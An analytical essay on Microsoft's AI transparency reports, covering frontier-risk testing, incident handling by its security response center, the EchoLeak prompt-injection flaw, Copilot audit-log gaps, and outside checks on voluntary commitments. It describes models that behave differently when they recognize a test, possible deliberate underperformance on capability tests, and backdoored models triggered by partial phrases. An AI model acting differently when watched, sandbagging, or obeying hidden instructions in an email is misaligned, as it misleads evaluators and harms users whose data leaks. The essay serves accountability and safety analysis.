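For biological risks, Microsoft has added a benchmark for biology research to its internal testing platform. It also supports the Frontier Model Forum's grants for "wet-lab" research, in which scientists use laboratory experiments to study these risks and evaluate safeguards.

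Experiments of this kind can reveal what written tests miss. A model may answer every question about a procedure correctly, but a beginner following its advice might still fail because the work requires manual skill or equipment the model didn't mention. A model with a mediocre test score might still help a beginner by spotting the one mistake that was holding them back. Microsoft's account of the grants includes no amounts or findings.

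Outsiders also seem to look for these problems. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were among the most common subjects of the submissions Microsoft received about its AI in 2025.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have also shared information on risks under an agreement announced in 2025. This could be useful if one company finds a new way around safeguards that others rely on. But the exchange is between companies, so outsiders don't learn from it which problems Microsoft found in its own models.

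### Models that notice a test

The usefulness of any capability result depends on whether the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Microsoft summarizes research showing that some reasoning models don't. Its researchers call this a Hawthorne effect, after the American factory where workers in a series of studies seemed to change their behavior because someone was watching them.

The finding that models comply more readily with hypothetical requests doesn't by itself prove that recognizing a test changes their behavior. A model might answer such a request more freely because it seems harmless, even if it hasn't recognized a test. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to keep the request the same and change only the signs that it is part of an evaluation. The summary doesn't state whether they did this, name the models, or give the size of the effect.

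A calculation shows how much the effect could distort a result. Suppose the model recognizes a share *p* of test prompts as tests, and gives harmful answers at rate *a* when it recognizes a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't. The measured rate is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate in real use is *b*.

Suppose a model recognizes 60% of the test prompts as tests. If it gives harmful answers 10% of the time when it recognizes a test and 4% of the time otherwise, the measured rate is 7.6%, almost twice the actual rate of 4%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 5%, the measured rate is 2.6%, about half the actual rate of 5%. The finding on hypothetical prompts fits the first case better, but a company can't assume that tests overstate the risk for every model.

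For frontier risk, testers also need to know what a model can do, even if it would normally refuse. A model that deliberately did worse when it recognized such a test could get a capability level that was too low. Microsoft's summary is a good reason for a company to publish how it checked for test recognition along with any capability level, though the summary concerns harmful requests and isn't evidence that these models hide their abilities.

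Microsoft also reports research on backdoored models, which someone has trained to show a hidden behavior only when they encounter a trigger phrase. A backdoored coding model, for instance, might write safe code except when a prompt contains the word "deploy". Ordinary tests would miss the problem unless they happened to include the trigger.

The researchers found that part of a trigger, such as "dep", could be enough to activate the behavior, which makes the search easier because a scanner doesn't have to guess the whole phrase. They used this finding to develop a tool that looks for possible triggers at scale. The tool could help Microsoft check models it gets from elsewhere, although the summary doesn't include the number of backdoors it found or missed.

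### Whether the balance is right

Microsoft has good reason to give everyday harms most of the space. It mainly sells widely used products, many of which run on other companies' models. Microsoft reports that people ask more than 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products, including Bing. If one in 10,000 of those questions led to a dangerously wrong answer, there would be more than 5,000 such answers a day. People are far more likely to encounter a false health claim or an AI-assisted scam than a weapon designed with a Microsoft model.

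The share of a report's text about frontier risk is a poor measure of how much effort Microsoft spends on it, since a difficult test can take months and produce one number. A long chapter on catastrophic risks without any results would raise that share, but readers would learn very little from it.

Microsoft now acts as a frontier developer. It helped found the Frontier Model Forum, signed the 2024 safety commitments, wrote a framework for dangerous capabilities and trains its own general-purpose reasoning models. It has told the public that advanced models could threaten national security, so it owes the public some account of what it found when it tested its own models.

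This second argument is stronger, but it supports changing the content more than adding pages. The report could still give 19% of its space to everyday harms. Microsoft could add a table with one row for each model it assessed that year, listing the date, the capabilities tested, the level for each, who did the testing and any safeguard that followed. Publishing a level such as "low" for biological weapons doesn't reveal how to build one. At about 20 words a row, ten models would take 200 words, or less than 1% of the text counted here for 2026.

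## Reported vulnerabilities and incidents

In 2025 the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which investigates reported flaws in the company's products, received over 11,000 submissions and turned more than 600 of them into full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft published these figures in 2026 with a breakdown of the cases by type. They are closer to measuring outcomes than most numbers in the three reports, because they concern problems people found in products already in use.

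### How a report becomes a case

Researchers send their findings to MSRC through an online portal. A case from September 2025 shows what happens next. In Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), researchers at a company that sells monitoring software describe how Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, failed to record some changes to an agent's settings. They dated each step:

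1. On September 2 they reported the problem.
2. On September 3 MSRC acknowledged the report and opened a case.
3. On September 15 MSRC confirmed that it could reproduce the problem and started looking for a fix.
4. On September 23 it rated the severity as "important".
5. By October 5 it had fixed the logging of new changes.

The repair took at most 33 days. MSRC opened the case 12 days before it confirmed the problem, so "case" here meant an investigation, not a proven flaw. If Microsoft uses the word the same way in its annual report, the 600 cases include some in which it found nothing wrong.

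In November, two of the four kinds of record that MSRC had fixed were missing again. MSRC worked on another fix, but in March 2026 it told Datadog Security Labs that its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. Datadog's researchers were still seeing it. If Microsoft counted closed cases but not the ones it had to reopen, this case would appear as a success.

MSRC doesn't accept reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and directs people to the reporting tools inside each product or to a separate web form. The 11,000 submissions therefore probably leave out most reports of this material. Microsoft doesn't say whether that figure includes complaints that ordinary users make through a product's reporting button.

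### How the bug bar sorts reports

MSRC sorts reports about AI systems with a published severity scheme that Microsoft calls a "bug bar". Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced it as an addition to the company's existing schemes for other software. The bug bar has one set of rules for security flaws and another for harmful content.

A security flaw gets a severity rating based on what an attacker could do or how sensitive the exposed data is. MSRC also considers how easy the attack would be. These are some of the published ratings:

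| Flaw | Condition | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (planting instructions that the model obeys) | Attacker can steal another user's data or act for that user, who doesn't have to do anything | Critical |
| Prompt injection | Same result, but the user must click something | Important |
| Copying a model through its answers | Confidential model | Critical |
| Extracting what other users typed | Confidential text | Important |
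| Reconstructing records from the training data | Confidential records | Important |
| Working out whether a record was in the training data | Confidential record | Moderate |
| Working out whether a record was in the training data | Public record | Low |

Microsoft rates a flaw as critical if an instruction hidden in an email works as soon as an assistant reads the message, but only as important if the recipient first has to click a link. The severity labels for sensitive data come from its scheme for online services, where the company says it always prioritizes fixing important and critical flaws.

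Some discoveries don't count at all. A person who persuades a chatbot to reveal its system message hasn't found a vulnerability under this scheme.

Microsoft divides harmful content into eleven categories, including hate speech, self-harm, election misinformation and unfair treatment of particular groups. The Microsoft Security Response Center decides only whether a report is in scope and gives it no severity rating. To decide, it considers how detailed the model's answer was, whether the information was already available, and how the user was interacting with the product. An answer about chemical weapons, for instance, is in scope only if it contains information that isn't readily available to the public.

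The difference leads to odd results. A report that a chatbot encouraged someone to commit suicide gets no rating, while a successful guess that a public document was in the training data is rated "low". Microsoft has some reason not to rate harmful content, since the harm from an answer depends heavily on who reads it. But its security ratings are based on the damage a flaw could cause, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The company could rate harmful content in a similar way, with a higher severity if the product gives the answer to an ordinary question than if it does so only after a long attempt to trick it.

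Microsoft hasn't assigned severity ratings to its content cases, so it has none to publish. It says this applies "at this stage", so it may add ratings later.

### What the 2025 figures count

About 5.5% of the submissions became full cases. This may be the share of AI reports that Microsoft investigated fully, but it isn't clear that all 11,000 submissions concerned AI, since MSRC also handles reports on Windows and other software. If the total includes those, the 5.5% measures how much of MSRC's work involved AI rather than how it treated AI reports.

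The first reading is more likely. Microsoft says the most frequent subjects of "these submissions" were malicious use, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, and command injection (getting a system to run an attacker's commands). A general inbox for software flaws would be unlikely to have weapons near the top. However, "these submissions" could refer only to the 600 that became cases, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

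The chart in Microsoft's report sorts cases by impact. The table adds an approximate count for each group, assuming the chart covers 600 cases. The explanations use the ordinary computer security meanings, because Microsoft doesn't define the groups in the chart's endnotes.

| Impact | Share | Cases out of 600 | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | 28.0% | 168 | Outside the bug bar |
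| Information disclosure | 21.3% | 128 | Someone can see data they shouldn't |
| AI-derived harm | 13.0% | 78 | Presumably harmful output |
| Spoofing | 7.8% | 47 | Posing as another person or system |
| Not a safety harm | 7.4% | 44 | Presumably output Microsoft judged acceptable |
| Elevation of privilege | 5.6% | 34 | Gaining permissions without authority |
| Remote code execution | 5.0% | 30 | Running a program on someone else's computer |
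| No repro | 4.5% | 27 | Microsoft couldn't reproduce the problem |
| Defense in depth | 2.7% | 16 | Weakness in one of several protections |
| Tampering | 2.1% | 13 | Changing data without authority |
| Security feature bypass | 1.9% | 11 | Getting around a protection |
| Denial of service | 0.6% | 4 | Making a service unavailable |
| Repudiation | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 | Acting without leaving proof |

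In three of the groups, Microsoft found no vulnerability, found no safety harm or couldn't reproduce the problem. Together these groups make up 39.9% of the total, or about 240 cases. The remaining 360 or so are about 3.3% of all submissions.

The 28% share for "not a vulnerability" could mean that many researchers misunderstand the rules, which is roughly Microsoft's explanation, or that the rules are too narrow. If 100 of the 168 reports concerned revealed system messages, most of those would be harmless and the scheme would be working as Microsoft intended. If many described an agent that took a damaging action the bug bar doesn't mention, Microsoft would need to change the scheme. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because Microsoft doesn't give the reasons for rejection.

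It would also help readers if this part of the report linked to Microsoft's severity scheme for AI. The words "Bug Bar" link to the scheme for Windows instead, and the address of the AI scheme is in an earlier endnote.

The 0.1% in the last row of the chart also doesn't fit a total of 600, because a single case would be 0.17%, which rounds to 0.2%. For one case to appear as 0.1%, the total must be at least 667, but no total from 667 to 699 produces all thirteen percentages with normal rounding. The chart may cover a different set of cases from the "more than 600", or it may contain small errors.

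In endnote 42, Microsoft calls the data "inherently noisy" and says readers should treat the results as "directional rather than precise measurements". It also describes the dataset as "sufficiently representative", which suggests that it is not a complete count. Giving percentages to one decimal place implies more precision than this warning supports. The figure of about 80 cases of AI-derived harm is therefore a rough estimate.

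### Missing details and earlier reports

In endnote 41, Microsoft identifies information disclosure and AI-derived harm as the largest groups of "actionable" issues. A reader can't tell from this how serious the issues were. The 128 information-disclosure cases could be mostly low-severity findings about public data, or could include 20 ways to steal private email.

Microsoft also doesn't say how long repairs took. Customers would learn much more from the median repair time and the times for the slowest tenth of cases than from the total, since an attacker can use a flaw until Microsoft fixes it. The company must know when it opened and closed each case.

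The breakdown doesn't name products either. Microsoft reports growth in prompt injection against coding assistants and in attacks hidden in images, audio and QR codes, but gives no numbers. A company deciding whether to let its programmers use an AI agent would want to know whether there were five such cases or 150.

The number of people affected is the hardest of these to provide. Researchers often find a flaw before anyone uses it, and Microsoft may not be able to tell whether an attack happened. In those cases, it could still publish how many customers' systems had the flaw and say that it found no attacks.

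The governance chapters of the first two reports have no incident totals to compare with the 2025 figures. In 2024 Microsoft listed the AI bug bar among its security frameworks and mentioned rapid containment of AI problems. A year later it said incident response was one of the sources the Office of Responsible AI uses to decide which new policies to write. The 2026 figures are an improvement because both earlier passages only describe procedures.

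Microsoft also says that in 2025 it formalized incident "playbooks" on 13 topics. A playbook sets out who does what when something goes wrong. If an agent started sending confidential files to strangers, for example, MSRC might investigate, the product team might turn off the feature, and lawyers might work out which customers the company had to notify. Employees practice with discussion exercises and drills. Microsoft doesn't list the 13 topics or say how many times teams used one of the playbooks in a real incident.

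### The missing audit-log entries

Microsoft describes one AI incident at some length in its 2026 account of post-release work. It concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the company's office software, and the Unified Audit Log, where customers can see what their users and administrators have done. If an employee asks Copilot to summarize a file, the log should record that Copilot opened the file.

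Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, found that the audit log didn't always record the files Copilot summarized. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that a user only had to ask Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, and the log would have no record of the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential plans this way without leaving the usual trace.

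Korman found the flaw by accident. He was trying to produce log entries to test a feature his company was developing, and he noticed that some were missing. Ordinary users could therefore have caused gaps without meaning to.

He may not have been the first to find it. Pistachio later added a note to the post saying that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, he did so in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Microsoft's 2026 report calls the issue "novel", but if this history is right, the flaw had been public for about a year when the company finished fixing it.

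| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Bargury describes the logging problem at Black Hat, according to heise online |
| July 4, 2025 | Korman finds the problem and reports it to MSRC |
| July 7 | MSRC changes the status of the report to "reproducing" |
| July 10 | Korman notices that Copilot's behavior has changed |
| August 2 | Microsoft tells him it will release a full fix on August 17 |
| August 14 | Microsoft tells him it has no plans to disclose the problem |
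| August 19 | Korman publishes his account |
| September 2026 | Microsoft describes the incident in its annual report |

The fix seems to have worked. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, August 22, 2025) describes a test in which Copilot was asked to summarize a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record now included the files that Copilot had read. This was one test by one customer, but it used almost the same request that had caused the problem.

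The dispute is about whether Microsoft should have told customers about the flaw. Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a flaw. MSRC first answered that it assigns these numbers when customers need to take action, and that Microsoft would install this fix for them. When Korman objected that this did not match the company's policy, MSRC explained that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". He accepted that this second reason matched the policy but thought the policy was wrong.

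There is a case for Microsoft's rule when a cloud company can fix a flaw without any work by its customers, because a notice about every such flaw could bury the few that need attention. But this flaw left customers with something to do, because installing the fix couldn't restore entries already missing from the log. A hospital that relied on the log to show who had opened patient files needed to know that it could be incomplete, and a lawyer might already have used the log as evidence.

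In 2026 Microsoft disclosed details that Korman didn't have. A separate internal logging system had recorded the activity missing from the customers' logs. Investigators analyzed more than 90 million security logs to find out how far the problem extended and which customers it might have affected. They found no evidence of customer harm and no confirmed exploitation.

This makes a large hidden attack less likely, but the search may not have been able to distinguish a dishonest employee's request from an honest one, because Copilot can open only files that the user already has permission to see. Suppose two employees each ask for a summary of a sales plan without including a link, one because they want a tidy answer and the other because they plan to take the information to a competitor. The internal logs might record both requests, but they wouldn't record the reasons for them.

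"No confirmed exploitation" also doesn't address Korman's main complaint, that a customer's log could be wrong even if nobody had bad intentions. To address it, Microsoft would have to say how many customers had missing entries and over what period. If its internal system did capture the activity, Microsoft may have been able to give each customer a list of the missing entries, but it doesn't say whether it tried.

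The 2026 account also omits dates, any researcher's name and a severity rating. Microsoft says the investigation was meant to identify customers who might be affected, but doesn't say how many it found or whether it told them. The only evidence about notification comes from outside Microsoft. According to heise online, Microsoft hadn't informed customers or the public, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* is similar and credits Korman with the disclosure. Much of this coverage relies on Korman's account, so it doesn't provide several independent confirmations. It also doesn't rule out that Microsoft contacted some customers privately after August 2025.

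Microsoft deserves some credit for including a case that had already brought it bad publicity. In the annual report, Microsoft says it investigated thoroughly and found no harm, but it doesn't mention having told the person who reported the flaw that it didn't plan to disclose it.

The incident also shows that the chart of cases is an unreliable guide to how common logging problems were. A flaw that lets someone act without leaving a record would normally count as "repudiation", which made up only 0.1% of cases, yet Korman and Datadog both reported missing records in 2025. MSRC may have put these reports in other categories, or it may not have counted Datadog's as an AI case, since it handled that one under its program for business software.

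### Other events that became public

Datadog's finding meant that someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off the recording of conversations and published the changes without creating the expected audit entries. That person could then have questioned the agent anonymously and extracted company data. Microsoft doesn't mention this case in the 2026 report's section on post-release work, where it says it restored "expected audit log coverage for Copilot interactions". That statement can still be true, because Datadog's case concerned changes to agents, not conversations with Copilot.

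A more famous flaw, EchoLeak, is also absent from that section. The company Aim Security made it public in June 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data available to the recipient, who didn't have to click anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, gave it a CVE number and said it had affected no customers. The rating fits the bug bar, which reserves "critical" for prompt injection of this kind.

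EchoLeak may well be one of the information-disclosure cases in the 2025 chart, but readers can't identify it there. Microsoft explains in an endnote on hidden instructions that once it identifies a way of stealing data, it can add a fixed block against it. EchoLeak would have been a good example, especially if Microsoft had said how long it took to add the block. Describing the case would have given attackers little help, since it was already public and fixed.

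In the third event, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March 2024 about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. He had found that it could produce violent and sexualized pictures, and he said Microsoft hadn't acted adequately on his warnings. Microsoft's first transparency report came out two months later. Its case study on Designer covers NewsGuard's test of misleading political images rather than the problem Jones raised.

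Microsoft may not have had time for a full answer, and the first report mostly covers 2023. But Jones said he started testing the product in December of that year. Microsoft could have shown readers how it handles a warning from its own staff by briefly describing what it found when it looked into his complaint, even if it concluded that he was wrong about some of it.

Microsoft would have to leave most of the 600 cases out of an annual report, but it could choose which to include by a fixed rule. For example, it could include every AI flaw it rated critical and every incident that left a customer's records incomplete. That rule would have covered both EchoLeak and the audit-log problem, whether or not the outcome made the company look good.

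## What outsiders can check

Outsiders can confirm that many of the things described in Microsoft's reports exist, such as its model documents, image labels and agreements with governments. It is much harder to confirm what happened inside the company, such as whether outside experts tested a model before its release. The eight White House commitments show the difference well because Microsoft didn't write that list for its own report.

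### The eight commitments

It isn't clear which Microsoft models the White House voluntary commitments cover. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the July 2023 text, which covers models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and gives GPT-4 and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, a general-purpose model from 2026 such as MAI-Thinking-1 very likely qualifies. If the frontier moves whenever a company releases a better model, a Microsoft model would qualify only if it were the most powerful in the world. Companies that joined in September 2023 accepted a wider text, which covers any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

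The companies also meant to keep the commitments only until regulation on the same issues came into force. President Biden's later executive order on AI is no longer in effect, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the companies' commitments.

The table takes the commitments in their ordinary sense, as promises about Microsoft's main AI models and products.

| Commitment | Evidence in the three reports | Kind of evidence | Can an outsider confirm it? |
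|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming inside and outside the company | 67 operations in 2024 and over 100 in 2025; ten general and eight specialist outside groups; failure rates for Designer and Phi | Process figures, a few outcome figures | Rarely; NewsGuard could confirm its test of Designer, but most of the outside groups have no name |
| Sharing information about risks | Frontier Model Forum; agreements with CAISI and AISI | Description | Yes for the agreements, no for what Microsoft shared |
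| Protecting unreleased model weights | Encryption, access controls and monitoring in 2024; nothing specific to weights in the 2026 chapters | Description | No |
| Outside reports of vulnerabilities | Over 11,000 submissions and 600 cases in 2025, with a breakdown | Process figures, some outcome figures | Partly; researchers know how MSRC handled their own reports, but can't recount the totals |
| Labels for AI-generated sound and images | Signed metadata and watermarks | Description | Yes, by testing the products |
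| Public reports on models | 40 Transparency Notes by 2025; 20 new cards in 2026; model cards and data summaries | Process figures | Yes for the documents, partly for the test results in them |
| Research on societal risks | Published papers; money for 18 university labs | Description, process figures | Yes for the papers, no for their influence on products |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | Computing and models for US researchers; a plan to train 20 million people by 2030 | Description, process figures | Yes for programs with named partners, no for most of their effects |

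None of the eight commitments has an outcome figure in all three reports. Whether outsiders can check a claim, with or without a figure, depends mostly on whether the thing it describes is public. For example, anyone can test Microsoft's image labels, which the company only describes, but nobody outside the company can recount its red-team operations, even though it gives a precise number.

Models that Microsoft releases openly are easier to check than its other products. A researcher can download Phi-4, ask it to guess personal facts from people's voices, and see whether a system message stops it, as Microsoft reported in 2025. The researcher's failure rates would differ somewhat from Microsoft's because the test prompts would be different, but a large difference would need an explanation.

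### Labels on AI-generated images

Image labeling is the clearest success. In 2023 Microsoft promised that Designer and Bing Image Creator would automatically add signed metadata about an image's origin when they created it, and it expected to finish the engineering by the end of that year. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to an international questionnaire, states that all images from Bing Image Creator include this metadata, called "Content Credentials".

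An outsider can test this claim in a few minutes by making an image, downloading the original file and opening it in a public tool that reads the credentials. One image without credentials would show that "all" is wrong. If all 300 images in a test had credentials, the true share of unmarked images would probably be below 1%.

The metadata can get lost when someone takes a screenshot of the image or uploads it to a site that removes metadata. Microsoft therefore also uses watermarks, which are part of the image itself. Outsiders would find the watermarks harder to test than the metadata unless Microsoft gave them a detector.

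In 2026 Microsoft described its progress less definitely, as "readiness to apply marking" across relevant products. It didn't report what share of its AI-generated images, audio and video carries a label. In July 2026 it signed the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which gives outsiders another document to judge it against.

### Outside tests of Microsoft's own models

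The clearest failure concerns outside red teaming. The White House text calls for independent experts to take part in testing every major release it covers. Microsoft made a more specific promise in its own 2023 document. It would have at least one independent outside expert test new, highly capable foundation models that it trained itself for dangerous capabilities before release. Microsoft also promised to write a safety plan for such models before training them.

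Three years later, Microsoft had an obvious opportunity to show with MAI-Thinking-1 that it had kept these promises. In its account of the model, the company doesn't mention an outside red team or a safety plan, or name any other model that outsiders tested before release.

This isn't evidence that Microsoft broke either promise. The company never defined "highly capable", so it could argue that a medium-sized model doesn't qualify. It promised to share the summarized results only with "key stakeholders", who might be customers or governments. Microsoft could therefore keep this promise without the public knowing, so the promise does little to build public trust.

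Outsiders have even less evidence about how Microsoft protects model weights, but the company has a better reason for withholding it, since a detailed account of its defenses could help someone steal the weights.

### How Wang and colleagues scored Microsoft

Wang and colleagues checked all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question asked. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

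Microsoft got 22 of the 30 points, or 73.3%. It came fourth, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%). The average was 53.3%.

| Commitment | Microsoft | Average | Where Microsoft missed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 1 of 3 (33%) | 35% | Outside red teaming; coverage of all the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 (75%) | 53% | Sharing non-public information with government |
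| Model weight security | 2 of 3 (67%) | 23% | Program to detect insider threats |
| Outside reports of vulnerabilities | 2 of 2 (100%) | 34% | None |
| Labels and watermarks | 4 of 4 (100%) | 92% | None |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 (71%) | 64% | Safety evaluations; societal risks |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 (75%) | 55% | Authority and resources for a trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 (67%) | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI |

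Microsoft scored below the average on only one commitment, red teaming. It got the point for red teaming by its own staff but missed another because its published testing framework didn't cover models that act autonomously or copy themselves.

Microsoft's perfect score for labels is a little less impressive than it seems, because 14 of the 16 companies got one. The researchers gave many of them the points automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. Microsoft earned its points with labels on real products.

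Microsoft's score measures what it has published, which may differ from what it has done. Wang and colleagues used no leaks, press reports or outside tests, partly so that every company could control its own score. Six of Microsoft's 22 points are based only on a 2023 document in which the company described its own practices. For example, it got a point for limiting access to model weights because it had written that it uses strong access controls, and a company that protected its weights but never wrote about it would not get that point.

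The ranking also depends on individual scoring decisions. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is the whole gap between Microsoft and Google. The question on insider threats was probably a close call. The researchers found no description of an insider threat program for Phi or Microsoft's AI services, but Microsoft wrote in its 2024 transparency report that it watches for threats from inside the company when it runs highly capable models. The researchers may have missed this passage, or decided that watching for threats is not the same as having a program.

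Only the first transparency report came out before the researchers' cutoff of December 31, 2024. Their search included transparency reports, and this one was probably their source on outside red teaming. They noted that Microsoft "reports building external red-teaming capacity" without making clear whether outside experts had tested its models, which closely matches a passage in the 2024 report. The report seems to have counted as evidence on this question, but not enough to earn Microsoft the point. Most of Microsoft's points for public reporting came from Phi-4's technical report and model card.

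Microsoft would probably score higher on the same questions now. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing information with government through agreements with the US institute that later became CAISI, and Microsoft has since signed one too. Its work with outside specialists might also earn the point for outside red teaming. Both points would bring its score to 24, or 80%. But the second would depend on how the researchers treated unnamed outside groups and models, and other companies have also had time to improve.

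### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known AI transparency scores come from an index that rates foundation model developers on 100 points, covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It also finds that companies often publish their evaluation results but say too little about their methods or the role of outsiders, and that others often can't reproduce the results. Microsoft's 2026 report has the same weaknesses, and it often leaves out the results too.

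The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they ended up in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a very high one. These results may not include Microsoft, because the forum had six members at the end of 2024 and the index scored only five.

Microsoft did take part in the previous edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The researchers contacted 19 developers, and Microsoft was one of the 14 that provided reports on the 100 indicators. The average score had risen from 37 in October 2023 to 58, and the researchers concluded that the index had helped to improve transparency. This is some evidence that companies disclose more when an outsider asks all of them the same questions, but the improvement may not last, given the fall in 2025.

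### Independent material in the 2026 report

Microsoft links to a lot of outside material in its 2026 report. Most of it confirms that a partnership or research project exists, and little of it tests a Microsoft product.

For example, Australia's government has put its memorandum with Microsoft online, so readers can check the terms without relying on Microsoft's summary. Agreements like this don't include the results of the later research.

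MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI tests, could provide stronger evidence. With Microsoft's support, it is working on a benchmark that measures how much a system's safety declines when someone attacks it. If a chatbot handled 95% of dangerous requests safely in normal use but only 75% during an attack, the decline would be 20 percentage points. Microsoft describes the benchmark but gives no result for any of its own products. A published score would let customers compare a Microsoft model with its competitors on a test that Microsoft doesn't run by itself.

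Microsoft also commissioned its second assessment of AI and human rights, this one on the effects of generative AI. The endnotes link to an executive summary. An outside assessor may notice problems that employees are used to, but Microsoft chose the subject, and readers of the summary can't see everything the assessor found.

Microsoft links to the attack prompts from its public challenge and to the code for TaskTracker, a method for detecting hidden instructions by examining a model's internal activity. Anyone with the right skills can rerun the code and check the method for mistakes, but that wouldn't show how often attacks succeed against Microsoft 365 Copilot.

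### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tests

The 2026 report's best evidence of an outside check is a list of products certified under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. To certify a company, an auditor checks whether it has policies, clear responsibilities, risk assessments and ways to find and correct problems, and whether employees follow them. The certificate covers this management system and doesn't mean that an AI model passed a safety test.

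An auditor reviewing Copilot Health might ask who approved the risk assessment, when the team last updated it and what happened after a complaint. The auditor wouldn't normally ask the product 1,000 medical questions and count the dangerous answers. A product with a well-run management system could still give bad advice, although a good system should make it more likely that someone notices.

Microsoft lists nine certified products: Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft Security Copilot, Copilot Studio, GitHub Copilot, Dragon Copilot, Dragon Copilot's version for radiologists, and Copilot Health. Bing Image Creator and the MAI models are not listed, but the list may be incomplete because Microsoft introduces it with "including". A customer should check the scope and date on the certificate, since a certificate for a platform doesn't automatically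 cover everything people build on it.

These certificates are still useful because they show that someone outside the company has looked at internal records, which neither Wang and colleagues nor the index's researchers could do.

The certificates don't cover the figures in the transparency report, and the report, unlike Microsoft's financial accounts, has no outside auditor's statement, so readers have to trust Microsoft's count of 450 Sensitive Use reviews.

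An auditor could check that count with fairly little work by picking 50 cases at random and requesting their records. If five turned out to be submissions that nobody reviewed in full, the true number of reviews would be closer to 400.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

Microsoft decides what to cover in its own report, but it has less freedom under the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD runs this voluntary reporting system, which grew out of the G7, and participating companies answer a common set of questions. Microsoft published its answers in April 2025, two months before its second transparency report, so the two are easy to compare.

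One question was how the company defines and classifies risks. Microsoft answered with the three capabilities it then tracked under its Frontier Governance Framework:

- significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks;
- advanced autonomy, which means completing expert-level tasks without help, including AI research.

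It also explained how Microsoft acts on an assessment. Microsoft may deploy a model with low or medium risk if it has appropriate safeguards. A model with high or critical risk needs further review and stronger protections before deployment. If Microsoft finds a risk it can't reduce enough, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

Microsoft's June report describes the framework but omits the capabilities and the risk levels. The framework was already public, so Microsoft wasn't hiding them. Microsoft was asked for them in the questionnaire, but nobody required it to include them in its own report. Microsoft's answer to the questionnaire doesn't give the risk level of an actual model either.

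Another question was whether and how Microsoft uses independent outside experts. The company answered that qualified outside experts take part in evaluations before it deploys highly capable models covered by the framework. In 2026 it added the number of outside groups and the subjects they covered, but no longer said when they did their tests.

Taken together, Microsoft's statements come close to a claim that specialists test every model under the framework before its release. Outsiders could check such a claim, but they would still need a list of the models.

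The questionnaire also asked about the limits of risk measurements. Microsoft answered that many common benchmarks don't predict a system's behavior in real use well, and that they cover fewer languages than the models do. A company choosing what to say about its own tests could easily leave this out.

The format also has weaknesses. When asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, Microsoft answered only "yes". The answers are still the company's own account, and the questions no longer come entirely from outside, because Microsoft took part in the OECD-led group that developed the second version, released in May 2026. Over 50 organizations have promised to report under that version, which should at least make them easier to compare.

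### What the law adds

California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators.

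Microsoft is far above the California law's revenue threshold, but it doesn't disclose in its 2026 report how much computing it used to train MAI-Thinking-1, so readers can't tell from the report whether the law covers it as a developer. Microsoft updated its framework in early 2026 to align with "emerging regulatory requirements" and added more about outside evaluators. The California law may have been one reason for the update, though Microsoft doesn't name it in that passage.

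Another California law requires companies to publish information about the data they used to train generative AI. Microsoft published summaries for MAI-Image-1, Phi-4-Reasoning and other models before the law took effect. Outsiders can check that the summaries exist and can compare them with other companies' summaries. They generally can't check whether a summary is complete, because they don't have the training data.

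European Union rules give regulators more information than the public. Under the AI Act, a company must publish a summary of the content it used to train a general-purpose model. The EU's code of practice adds more detailed documentation, mainly for regulators and companies that build on the model. For the most capable models, a company also sends the EU's AI Office a full report on safety and security, and the public may get only a summary.

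For MAI-Image-1, Microsoft published both a data summary and a model card under the code. A regulator could still learn much more about a Microsoft model than readers of the transparency report can. The regulator's access can protect the public even if the details stay secret, as long as the regulator has the time and skill to examine them.

Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. An audit could address the main weakness of self-reporting, but its direct value to outsiders will depend on how much of the result becomes public.

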